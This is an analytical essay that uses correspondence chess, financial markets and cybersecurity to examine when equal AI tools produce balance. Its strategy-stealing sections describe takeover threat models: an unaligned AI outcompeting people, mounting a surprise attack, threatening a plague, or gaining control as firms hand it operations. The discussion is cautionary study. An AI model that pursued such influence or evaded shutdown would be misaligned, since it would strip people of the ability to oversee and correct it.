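|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
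| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

(The first final had 91 games, but the scores of six are missing.)

The last two figures would be higher without two unusual events. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of 16 games, while the others drew 116 of their 120 games against each other, or 97%. In the 33rd, all ten wins came from the death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, during the tournament. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. Tani (2026) reports in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all as draws.

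Draws are also common outside the finals. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts their share in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. So many draws have also made Elo ratings less useful, because the ratings of players who always draw with each other converge regardless of skill. Lockwood (2021), in *Congress proposal 2021-033 Develop a Bespoke Rating System for ICCF*, called the existing rating system no longer fit for purpose.

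### How the 32nd champion won

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. Three other players had the same score, and he finished ahead of them by a quarter of a point on the tie-break. One of his wins came from a clerical error, as he admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Hans Berliner won the fifth final, played from 1965 to 1968, with 12 more wins than losses.

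Edwards recalls that the chess engines available to the public in 1996 were too weak to affect play much. Later engines were strong but misjudged some positions, which a hard-working player could find. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards gained an advantage by knowing where the engines that both players could use were wrong. He prepared a move that seems to lose a piece. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, writes that engines rated the move as bad even after days of calculation. When he entered the position that arises a few moves later, they rated it as winning. Lobanov could have run the same test but had no reason to.

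Such opportunities have become rare. Against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, Edwards spent dozens of moves manoeuvring behind a fixed line of pawns, hoping to lure one of Osipov's pawns forward. Edwards believed the plan would work but would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules of chess allow a draw after 50 such moves. So he tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

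Older engines, databases and careful preparation had removed most of the wins before neural networks took over. The share of draws had already reached 88% in the 27th final, which ended in 2014, when the leading engines did not use neural networks. Edwards blames the draws on neural-network engines, which had taken over in the two years or so before the essay, but they at most removed the few wins that were left.

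### Did players with weaker computers fall behind?

Edwards's two servers could together examine nearly 100 million positions a second. As evidence that hardware matters, Edwards says Russian players finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad, a team event, mainly because sanctions had stopped them from getting high-performance computers. Edwards says this also partly explains the win over Lobanov.

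There is little evidence for this. The game against Lobanov dates from 2017, five years before the broad restrictions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 33rd final began in November 2022, after those restrictions, yet Tani lists three Russians among the ten joint champions. They may have bought their machines earlier or found other ways to rent computing power. A weaker computer may also make little difference once it is good enough to find a draw. Edwards says that not just anyone with a laptop could draw against the best correspondence players, and that avoiding defeat still takes an enormous amount of human work.

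### Equal tools do not always produce a draw

Chess, unlike many other contests, is probably a draw with best play. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaZero on ordinary chess and nine variants, then had it play thousands of games against itself. In every version, draws were more common when the program had a minute per move instead of a second. In ordinary chess, White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%, so the advantage of moving first shrank as both sides played better.

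The rules affect how much of the first-move advantage remains. In a chess variant called Torpedo, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White, who moves first, still scored 54.0% when both sides used the same program and had a minute per move.

Organisers can also make small advantages count by changing the scoring. In November 2025, Nickel helped start a trial tournament with 13 players under a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, while a draw scores 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 if neither does. Rutar expects this to make the first move considerably more valuable. The same players with the same engines could then produce clear winners, because they can get ahead without checkmate.

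Outside chess, giving both sides the same tools may leave each with an equal chance of disaster, because one side can still win outright. When two equally good duellists have identical pistols, one of them may well die. If two evenly matched states face a 2% chance each year that one of them conquers the other for good, there is a 64% chance that this will happen within 50 years.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

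Mathematicians use an argument called strategy stealing to prove that, in some games, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The argument works only in games where an extra move never hurts, so it doesn't apply to chess, where a player sometimes loses just because they have to move.

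The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the name for a broader idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals unlike ours could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources have a strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

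Christiano imagines that such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The reasoning, which he credits to the researcher Jessica Taylor, goes as follows:

1. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources. There are now 100 equal players, counting the AI.
2. Suppose the players compete for shares of a fixed total, so that their final shares add up to 100%.
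3. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, nothing distinguishes the AI from the others, so each player should expect to end up with 1%.
4. People together should therefore expect to keep 99%.

The assumption is about which strategies exist. It doesn't require people to copy the AI after seeing what it does, which might be too late. Two correspondence players with the same engine each score half the points on average, even if they never play the same move.

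### Where copying breaks down

The exception that worries Christiano most is a failure of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips may do well by building a more capable AI with the same goal. People can copy this plan only if they can build a capable AI that shares their goals. If they can't, only the paperclip AI can use the most powerful strategy available.

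Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in the comments on the post that even an obedient AI might compete badly. If it follows its user's immediate wishes, it will repeat the user's mistakes, and the user may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that he meant broader wishes, such as "make me money," with the user keeping control of the company and its profits. The AI could pursue these by methods the user would never have thought of. This answers the objection only if people can trust an AI whose plans they can't follow, which requires solving the alignment problem first.

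People also care about things other than long-term influence. Suppose they invest only a tenth of their 99% in gaining future influence and spend the rest on living well, while the AI invests all of its 1%. The AI then makes 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total investment. Christiano called this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai objected that people could lose much of the future's potential value even if the loss happened only once. Christiano also accepted that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this probably belonged on his list of exceptions.

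People's bodies and minds also make them vulnerable. An AI that doesn't need clean air or crops could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make the same threat. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. But if an aligned AI does whatever a particular person wants, an enemy can also defeat it by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, though many would find that miserable.

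### When one side has more to lose

The division into 100 equal players also assumes that influence is a fixed total, as in a zero-sum game. A war that ruins everything breaks this assumption. One critic's counterexample is a game between two players, A and B, who have nearly identical options:

1. A can attack, wait or surrender. An attack gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everything.
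2. If A waits, B has the same three choices, with the same odds in B's favour.
3. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

Both players value their own victory at 3 and destruction at 0. A finds B's victory acceptable and values it at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

If A waits, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from attacking and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from waiting, so B attacks. A then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. A would get 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from attacking first and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders immediately.

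Suppose B also valued a victory for A at 2. B would then expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 from waiting, more than the 1.8 from attacking. A would wait for the same reason, and each would win half the time. B's whole advantage therefore comes from minding destruction no more than defeat. A could copy B's tactics exactly and still do worse by A's own standards. B profits from A's wish to avoid destruction, like a driver in Chicken who can't be made to swerve and profits from the other driver's wish to avoid a crash.

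Surprise is another difficulty. A hostile AI's best plan might be a single attack that nobody can block, and the AI would have no trouble finding its human targets. People could likewise try to destroy the AI first with overwhelming force, but only if they knew that it existed, that it was hostile and where it was running.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the fact that people currently hold all the power. To lose it, they would first have to give some up irreversibly, which the essay argues they would do only by mistake if they want to keep it. This is a useful reply to the assumption that greater intelligence automatically brings control. But people may find the mistake hard to recognise. A company that lets an AI system run its purchasing may gain an advantage over its competitors, which then have a reason to do the same. Each decision could be sensible for the company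 making it, even if together they leave nobody able to switch the systems off safely.

### How quickly do AI rivals catch up?

The best chess engines are free, and anyone can download one in a few minutes. AI models spread more slowly. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Others keep the weights secret and let customers use the model only through the company's servers. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones.

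Rivals can shorten the delay by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. The stronger model's owner can ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but customers still see the answers and could use them for training.

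Distillation can't begin until a developer has access to the model it wants to imitate, so a rival that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind. The rival may also learn little about rare situations that its questions to the model didn't cover.

The gap between released models also understates the lead, because the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. If a laboratory uses a model privately for four months, and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the laboratory's lead is nine months. During the first four months, outsiders can't learn from the model's answers and may not know it exists.

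Two sides with identical model weights are still unequal if one has far more computers. A laboratory that can run 100,000 copies of a model can do much more research in a week than a rival that can run 1,000. In correspondence chess, extra computing power stops helping once both players can find a draw, but there may be no such point in science or weapons design.

### When does a lag of months matter?

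The same lag can mean very different gaps in capability. Suppose a useful output, such as the amount of research an AI system can do in a day, doubles at a steady rate, and a follower is always six months behind the leader.

| Time for output to double | Follower's output as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 1.6% |

A follower with 71% of the leader's output may be able to make up the difference with more money or better positions, as an odds-chess player does with an extra piece, but a follower with 1.6% probably can't. If AI systems speed up AI research, a lag that has been harmless for years could become dangerous without getting any longer. The lag might also shrink, since followers could use the same systems to catch up faster.

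What the leader can do before rivals catch up matters at least as much. If a company's better model wins it customers for six months, competitors can win them back with lower prices or a better model of their own. In financial markets, rivals who trade on the same signal reduce the leader's profit even sooner. But if the leader needs only three months to disable its rivals' computers or take control of a government, their models will arrive too late to prevent it.

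The 33rd correspondence chess final lasted more than two and a half years. A player who started with an engine six months out of date could have upgraded it long before the end, and would have suffered only if the old engine had already led to a lost position. A coup that could succeed overnight would leave defenders no time to upgrade, so a six-month lag would be harmless only if they could stop the coup with the tools they already had.

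Followers also need to know that they are behind before they can respond. A government that learns of a rival's new capability can spend more, seek allies or threaten retaliation even before it has the capability itself. If the leader keeps the capability secret, these responses start late. The leader can also lengthen the lag by denying rivals the hardware they need, as Edwards thought had happened to the Russian players. Those players could still play for draws, but a country that has fallen behind in a military contest may have no similar way to avoid defeat.

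## How fast do markets remove the profit from a better forecast?

A trader who acts on a forecast in a financial market starts to use up its profit before any rival copies it. Suppose a trader correctly forecasts that a share now selling for $100 will be worth $102 tomorrow. Suppose also that every 100,000 shares bought today raise the price by $1 and, for simplicity, that every buyer pays the price reached after all the day's buying. If the trader buys 100,000 shares, the price rises to $101 and the profit is $100,000, which is the most the forecast can earn. Buying 200,000 shares would raise the price to $102 and leave no profit.

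If nine traders have the same forecast, each does best, given what the others are doing, by buying 20,000 shares. The price rises to $101.80 and each trader makes $4,000. Together they make $36,000, about a third of what one trader could have made alone. The forecast is as accurate as before, but their buying has already moved today's price most of the way to the predicted price.

### Why some profit has to remain

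Market prices have to stay wrong by enough to pay for the research that corrects them. If prices reflected everything that research could uncover, research would earn nothing, so traders would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect what it could uncover. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1980, and *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) builds on it in a model of AI trading.

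Suppose the forecast in the example costs $4,000 in research. Nine traders just cover their costs. A tenth would reduce each trader's earnings to about $3,300, so nobody else joins, and the price stays 20 cents too low. If new software cuts the research cost to $1,000 for everyone, ten more traders can join, and all 19 just cover their costs. The price then comes within 10 cents of the right value. But if only one of the original nine has the software, that trader makes a $3,000 profit on every such forecast until the others get it.

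### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction. Some are self-fulfilling, as when a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail starts the run that ruins it. Meng and Chen also cite the Black–Scholes model for pricing options, which for a time became more accurate because traders adopted it. A forecast that a share will rise tends to defeat itself once people trade on it, because their buying raises today's price and leaves less of a rise to come. Unlike a striker, who wants the goalkeeper to guess wrong, traders can defeat a forecast without meaning to.

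The past prices that trading programs learn from include the effects of their own trades and their rivals'. Suppose a signal would normally come before a 2% rise, but the programs using it buy so quickly that a rise of only 0.6% is left by the time anyone could act on the data. The next version of each program will learn to expect a 0.6% rise after the signal. That may be too small to cover the cost of trading, even though the programs are no worse at finding patterns. If they all stop using the signal, the larger rise might return.

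### Stock predictors after publication

Academic journals provide a good test of how quickly this happens, because the publication date shows when a forecasting method became available to everyone. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict which stocks would do better than others. One is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. They compared each predictor's returns over three periods:

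1. The years that the original study covered.
2. The years after the study's data ended but before its publication.
3. The years after publication.

Average returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would on average have earned 0.74% a month in the second period and 0.42% in the third.

The second period helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors trading on the study. Researchers who test hundreds of patterns will find some that worked only by luck, and luck doesn't carry over to new data. Few investors could have read the study before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that this kind of statistical bias could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor from the publication and traded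 on it. Those investors removed about 43% of the 74% of the return that was left before publication.

Other findings fit this explanation. Returns were higher in stocks that are hard to trade in large amounts or that have large price swings unrelated to the wider market, and exploiting a pattern in such stocks costs more or carries more risk. After a predictor was published, portfolios built on it also began to move more like those built on other published predictors, as they would if the same investors were trading all of them. The predictors with the highest original returns fell the most, but this is weaker evidence, because the results most inflated by luck would fall the most even if no one traded on them.

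On average, 42% of the original return survived publication, and one earlier study that McLean and Pontiff cite found that momentum returns rose after the 1993 paper that made the pattern famous. Some of the surviving return may be compensation for risk. If a predictor identifies riskier stocks, investors will demand a higher return for holding them no matter how many people know about the predictor.

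### The race to be first

The most obvious forecasts lose their value in a fraction of a second. Futures contracts on the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, and funds that track the same index trade on exchanges elsewhere. When the futures price jumps, everybody watching can forecast that the fund's price will follow. The first firm to reach the fund's exchange can buy at the old price from someone who hasn't updated their offer yet, a practice traders call latency arbitrage.

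The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this trade in 2015. They found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, yet the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. This differs from the example of the nine traders because an exchange handles orders one at a time. The first order to arrive takes the whole profit, so extra competitors change who gets the profit without reducing it.

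Most of these races don't appear in ordinary market data, which leave out orders that fail. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that include the failed messages, covering 350 large companies on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. Each of the 100 largest had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

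An average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss a second later. But races made up about 22% of trading in the 100 largest companies. Extrapolating from nine weeks of data in one country, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The six most active firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, and none of them could count on winning a particular race.

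Each advantage therefore disappears almost immediately, but the fastest firms keep making money because new price changes keep starting new races. Nine weeks of data can't show whether the same six firms stay ahead for years. To stay ahead, they have to keep paying for faster equipment and connections, including microwave links between cities and space beside the exchange's computers.

The profit from being slightly faster also depends on the exchange's rules. An exchange could collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so that firms would have to compete on price instead of speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races to trade first would make trading 17% cheaper for investors.

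### The Medallion fund

The strongest evidence that a predictive edge can last for decades comes from Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician James Simons founded. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, before fees the fund returned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. A fund with an even chance of losing money each year would have about a one in two billion chance of going 31 years without a loss. The finance professor Bradford Cornell called Medallion's performance "the ultimate counterexample" to the hypothesis that markets are efficient.

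The fund does not need to predict any one price well. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, saying "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". Suppose each bet wins or loses $1 and the bets don't affect each other. After 100 bets, a trader who is right that often has an expected gain of $1.50, but luck typically moves the result by about $10 either way. After a million bets, the expected gain is $15,000, and luck typically moves the result by only about $1,000. Renaissance trades often enough to benefit from this. According to FA Mag, a US Senate subcommittee found that many of the firm's stock investments lasted minutes or seconds.

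An edge like this works only up to a certain size. A fund that began with $1 million and grew by 66% every year would have over $6 trillion after 31 years. Long before that, its own trades would drive prices all the way to its forecasts, as with the trader who buys 200,000 shares. *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent Independently Valued* (Bawa, 2026) notes that Medallion stopped taking outside money in 1993 and had bought out its last outside investor by 2005. The fund has limited its size by paying out profits, and most accounts put it at about $10 billion. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. That has made its owners extremely rich, but it is less than a hundredth of 1% of the value of the world's shares.

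Secrecy protects the fund from what happened to the 97 published predictors. According to a column excerpted in Hasnain's *Jim Simons Proved the Textbooks Wrong*, other traders eventually discover the fund's strategies and the firm then has to find new ones, although the strategies tend to stay profitable for decades. That would be far longer than most published signals last, but nobody outside the firm can check the claim.

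Outsiders also can't fully check the returns, which became public through Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons. The firm's July 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Bawa examined, states that outside valuers priced none of Medallion's assets, compared with 99% of the assets in two Renaissance funds that accept outside investors. The filing also lists 549 owners and $61.2 billion of gross assets for Medallion. The asset figure can't be compared directly with the $10 billion because it includes investments bought with borrowed money.

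This is a reason for caution, but not evidence of fraud. Bawa found the same answer for four employee funds at Citadel, another investment firm. Renaissance and people connected with it own 80% of Medallion, so if they inflated the returns, they would mostly be deceiving themselves. The reported returns are probably close to the truth, and even much lower returns would be remarkable.

### Does AI make signals fade faster?

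Meng and Chen argue that widespread use of AI shortens the life of every trading signal, because programs with similar designs and data find the same patterns. They measure a signal's life by its half-life, the time it takes for its excess return to fall by half:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra fading AI causes. They set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months, slightly under the five to seven years they quote for the period before AI. δ depends on how many institutions use AI and how similar their signals are. With 70% of institutions using it and a similarity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, they estimate a half-life of 18 months, which requires a δ of about 0.027.

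If the AI systems' signals had nothing in common, δ would be zero and signals would last as long as before. In the model, AI investment earns nothing after costs when every institution uses much the same system, but institutions keep paying for it because any that stopped would fall behind.

The 18-month figure has little independent support. Meng and Chen test the model on simulated portfolios and returns, which they generate to match some statistics of real ones. In these simulations, institutions' portfolios become 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. But Meng and Chen calibrate the simulated fall in fund returns to half-lives shrinking from about 60 months to 18, so its agreement with the formula can't confirm the formula.

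The paper's calculation of δ also has a problem. The paper says AI speeds up the fading of profits more in thin markets, where each trade moves the price a lot, but its formula divides by the size of that price movement, which makes the effect weaker in those markets. The general idea that similar systems compete away each other's profits is still plausible, and real portfolio data could test it. McLean and Pontiff's figures come from actual returns, but they predate investors' use of modern AI.

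### AI traders in live markets

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. An AI system that forecasts these events accurately can still lose money, because its forecasts must be more accurate than the price by enough to cover trading costs.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026. On the exchange Kalshi, where they chose from a fixed list of markets, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, which they joined in February and where they could search the whole exchange, they lost only 1.1% on average, although one never traded. Trading costs explain some of the losses. The gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, and a model that buys at 50 cents and can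 sell only at 48 immediately loses 4% of its stake.

Much larger groups of AI traders have also done badly. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed 3,505 accounts in which copies of one language model traded joke cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made profit difficult. On one day, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. This is an extreme form of the crowding Meng and Chen describe, since every account used the same model.

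Barton and colleagues' second group traded mostly with simulated money at live prices. It made a profit on 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary retail traders on the same exchange. The second group would have lost money even without fees.

Tests on past data can be repeated more often, but they can easily make a trader look better than it is. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly because it could trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news that came out at 4:05. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade. Models may also remember the period being tested. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly recalled whether stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day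 periods in 2022 about 75% of the time.

Wang then ran six small and medium-sized models 91 times through three periods of US stock trading, giving them each headline only after it was published. No run earned significantly more than its general exposure to the market and to well-known types of stock would explain. The models bought the stocks with the most positive news, but they traded once a week, and in Wang's 2026 data, prices showed no measurable further reaction an hour after a headline appeared.

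Some live tests have been more encouraging. *AI-Trader* (2025), which ran six models in real time across three markets, found that AI strategies earned excess returns more readily in highly liquid markets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day test, found that success in one market did not carry over to another and that models with high scores on general tests were not necessarily better traders. Luck can easily outweigh skill in tests this short. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

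Even a good forecast may add nothing to what the price already reflects. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, in the presidential contests it examined, no poll-based forecasting model would have let a trader profit by betting against Kalshi's prices. A trader who treated Polymarket's prices as forecasts would have made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national result but lost money on the races for governor. The national profit depended on a single election, so it is weak evidence that Polymarket's prices were the better forecasts.

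All these AI traders were general-purpose models, and several have newer successors. The published results also leave out the systems most likely to succeed. A firm whose AI could reliably beat the market would, like Renaissance, have reason to keep its methods secret, because publishing them would lose it money.

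## Does stronger AI on both sides favour cyberattack or defence?

Attackers and defenders in computer security both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let an attacker break into a system, steal data from it or stop it working. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, which stops every attacker from using it. AI tools that are better at finding flaws therefore help both sides, and it isn't obvious which side they help more.

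The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. Writers on security often treat it as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million will overcome $2 million. In two simple models, growing investment first favours the attacker and then the defender.

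### Gaps and saturation

One of the models is a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten points where an army could cross, at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each point, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at as few points as possible. If the two armies are always the same size, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives these results:

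| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defender's line is thin everywhere, so a moderate increase on both sides gives the attacker more soldiers to send through the gaps. But the line has only ten points to cover, so if both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold all of them.

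The other model concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed with probability p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker holds at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Unpatched flaws the attacker expects to hold | Chance of holding at least one |
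|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At p = 0.1, the attacker finds only about one flaw, which the defender has probably missed. At p = 0.95, both sides find nearly all the flaws, so the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

Large programs have many more than ten flaws, so both sides must find a larger share of them before defence becomes effective. With 1,000 flaws and p = 0.95, the attacker can expect to find about 48 that the defender missed. To reduce the attacker's chance of finding at least one such flaw to 0.39, both sides would have to find about 99.95% of the flaws.

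### When the flaw model fails

The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. If they fix only a share r of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them, the attacker can use any given flaw with probability p(1 − rp). With 90% fixed in time and p = 0.95, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw rises from 0.39 to 0.77. If defenders fix half or fewer in time, p(1 − rp) keeps rising until p = 1, so better search tools on both sides help the attacker at every level.

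It also assumes equal effort. If the defender finds 95% of the flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker's chance is 0.22. If the percentages are reversed, it is over 0.99. Defenders can gain this kind of advantage if they get the strongest models first, but it shrinks once open-weight models catch up.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose a new version of the program adds ten, and each side independently has a 50% chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker knows of at least one flaw the defender has missed is then 0.94, even if the defender has fixed every flaw in the old code. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run applies only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

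Assuming that the two searches are independent favours the attacker. Suppose five of the ten flaws are easy to find and five are hard, and each side finds each easy flaw with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.1. Each side still finds half the flaws on average, but the attacker's chance of holding an unpatched one drops from 0.94 to 0.61, because the two sides mostly find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might have this effect.

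There is now some evidence that attackers and defenders using AI find the same flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and give them a deadline to fix it before publishing. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cuts this deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer expects flaws to stay private for months. If attackers and defenders do find the same flaws, each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers could have used, but delaying a fix is also more dangerous.

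### Adding layers of defence

A defender can leave some flaws unfixed if an attacker also has to get past other protections, such as passwords, firewalls and alarms for unusual activity. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), considers what happens if AI lets attackers make enormous numbers of different attempts. If each of n defences fails with probability f, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through every defence is

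L = 1 − (1 − f^n)^N.

Lohn's example starts with ten weak defences, each of which fails 43% of the time. Five attempts then have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. If the attacker makes five million attempts, 27 such defences keep the chance below 0.1%. A millionfold increase in attempts therefore requires less than three times as many defences, because each added defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs.

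The same arithmetic can favour the attacker if attacks become better as well as more numerous. If stronger AI raises each defence's failure rate from 43% to 60%, the chance that at least one of the five million attempts gets through all 27 defences rises to over 99%.

Lohn assumes that the failure of one attempt doesn't change the odds for the next. This assumption favours attackers, since today's self-spreading programs mostly repeat a single technique, and a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. But the formula also multiplies the defences' failure rates together, which favours defenders because it is correct only if the defences fail independently. A stolen administrator's password might get an attacker past a dozen protections at once. If one attempt in a million finds a shortcut like this, five million attempts have a 99% chance of success, and adding more defences that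 the same shortcut bypasses won't help.

Attackers who learn from their failures need far fewer attempts than attackers who must beat every defence in a single attempt. Suppose an attacker has a one in 20 chance of beating each of ten defences on any try, and each defence stays broken once beaten. The attacker will then fail about 190 times on average before getting past all ten. An attacker who had to beat all ten in a single attempt would need about ten trillion attempts on average.

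Defences only delay such attackers, so the defender has to catch them before they get through. In another of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take about 20 attempts apiece to break. The defender notices 5% of attempts and repairs everything each time it catches someone. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is then below 5%. If the defender noticed 10% of attempts, that chance would fall to about one in 100 million, but if it noticed only 2.5%, a breach would be practically certain.

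Lohn leaves out sharing between attackers, on the grounds that anyone who shares widely risks tipping off the defender. This is reasonable for rival criminals but less so for thousands of copies of an AI system working for one group, which could share privately. Extra defences can also slow down the people who use the system. And some targets, such as a public website, may have only one or two protections between an attacker and the flaw.

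### More flaws found, more flaws exploited

Discovery of vulnerabilities grew very quickly in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year in CVE, the public register that numbers known flaws. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches that use AI.

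VulnCheck also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of the 48,150 flaws of 2025 and about 1,370 of the 97,664 flaws of 2026.

The share is also an unreliable measure. The website Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate it, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws but not the number of attacks. Counts of exploited flaws avoid this problem, and they have risen too. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that the official US list of exploited flaws had gained 324 entries by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

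Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. Google's researchers use a much narrower count of exploited flaws than VulnCheck, with 141 in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the monthly averages, from which the last row follows by subtraction:

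| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
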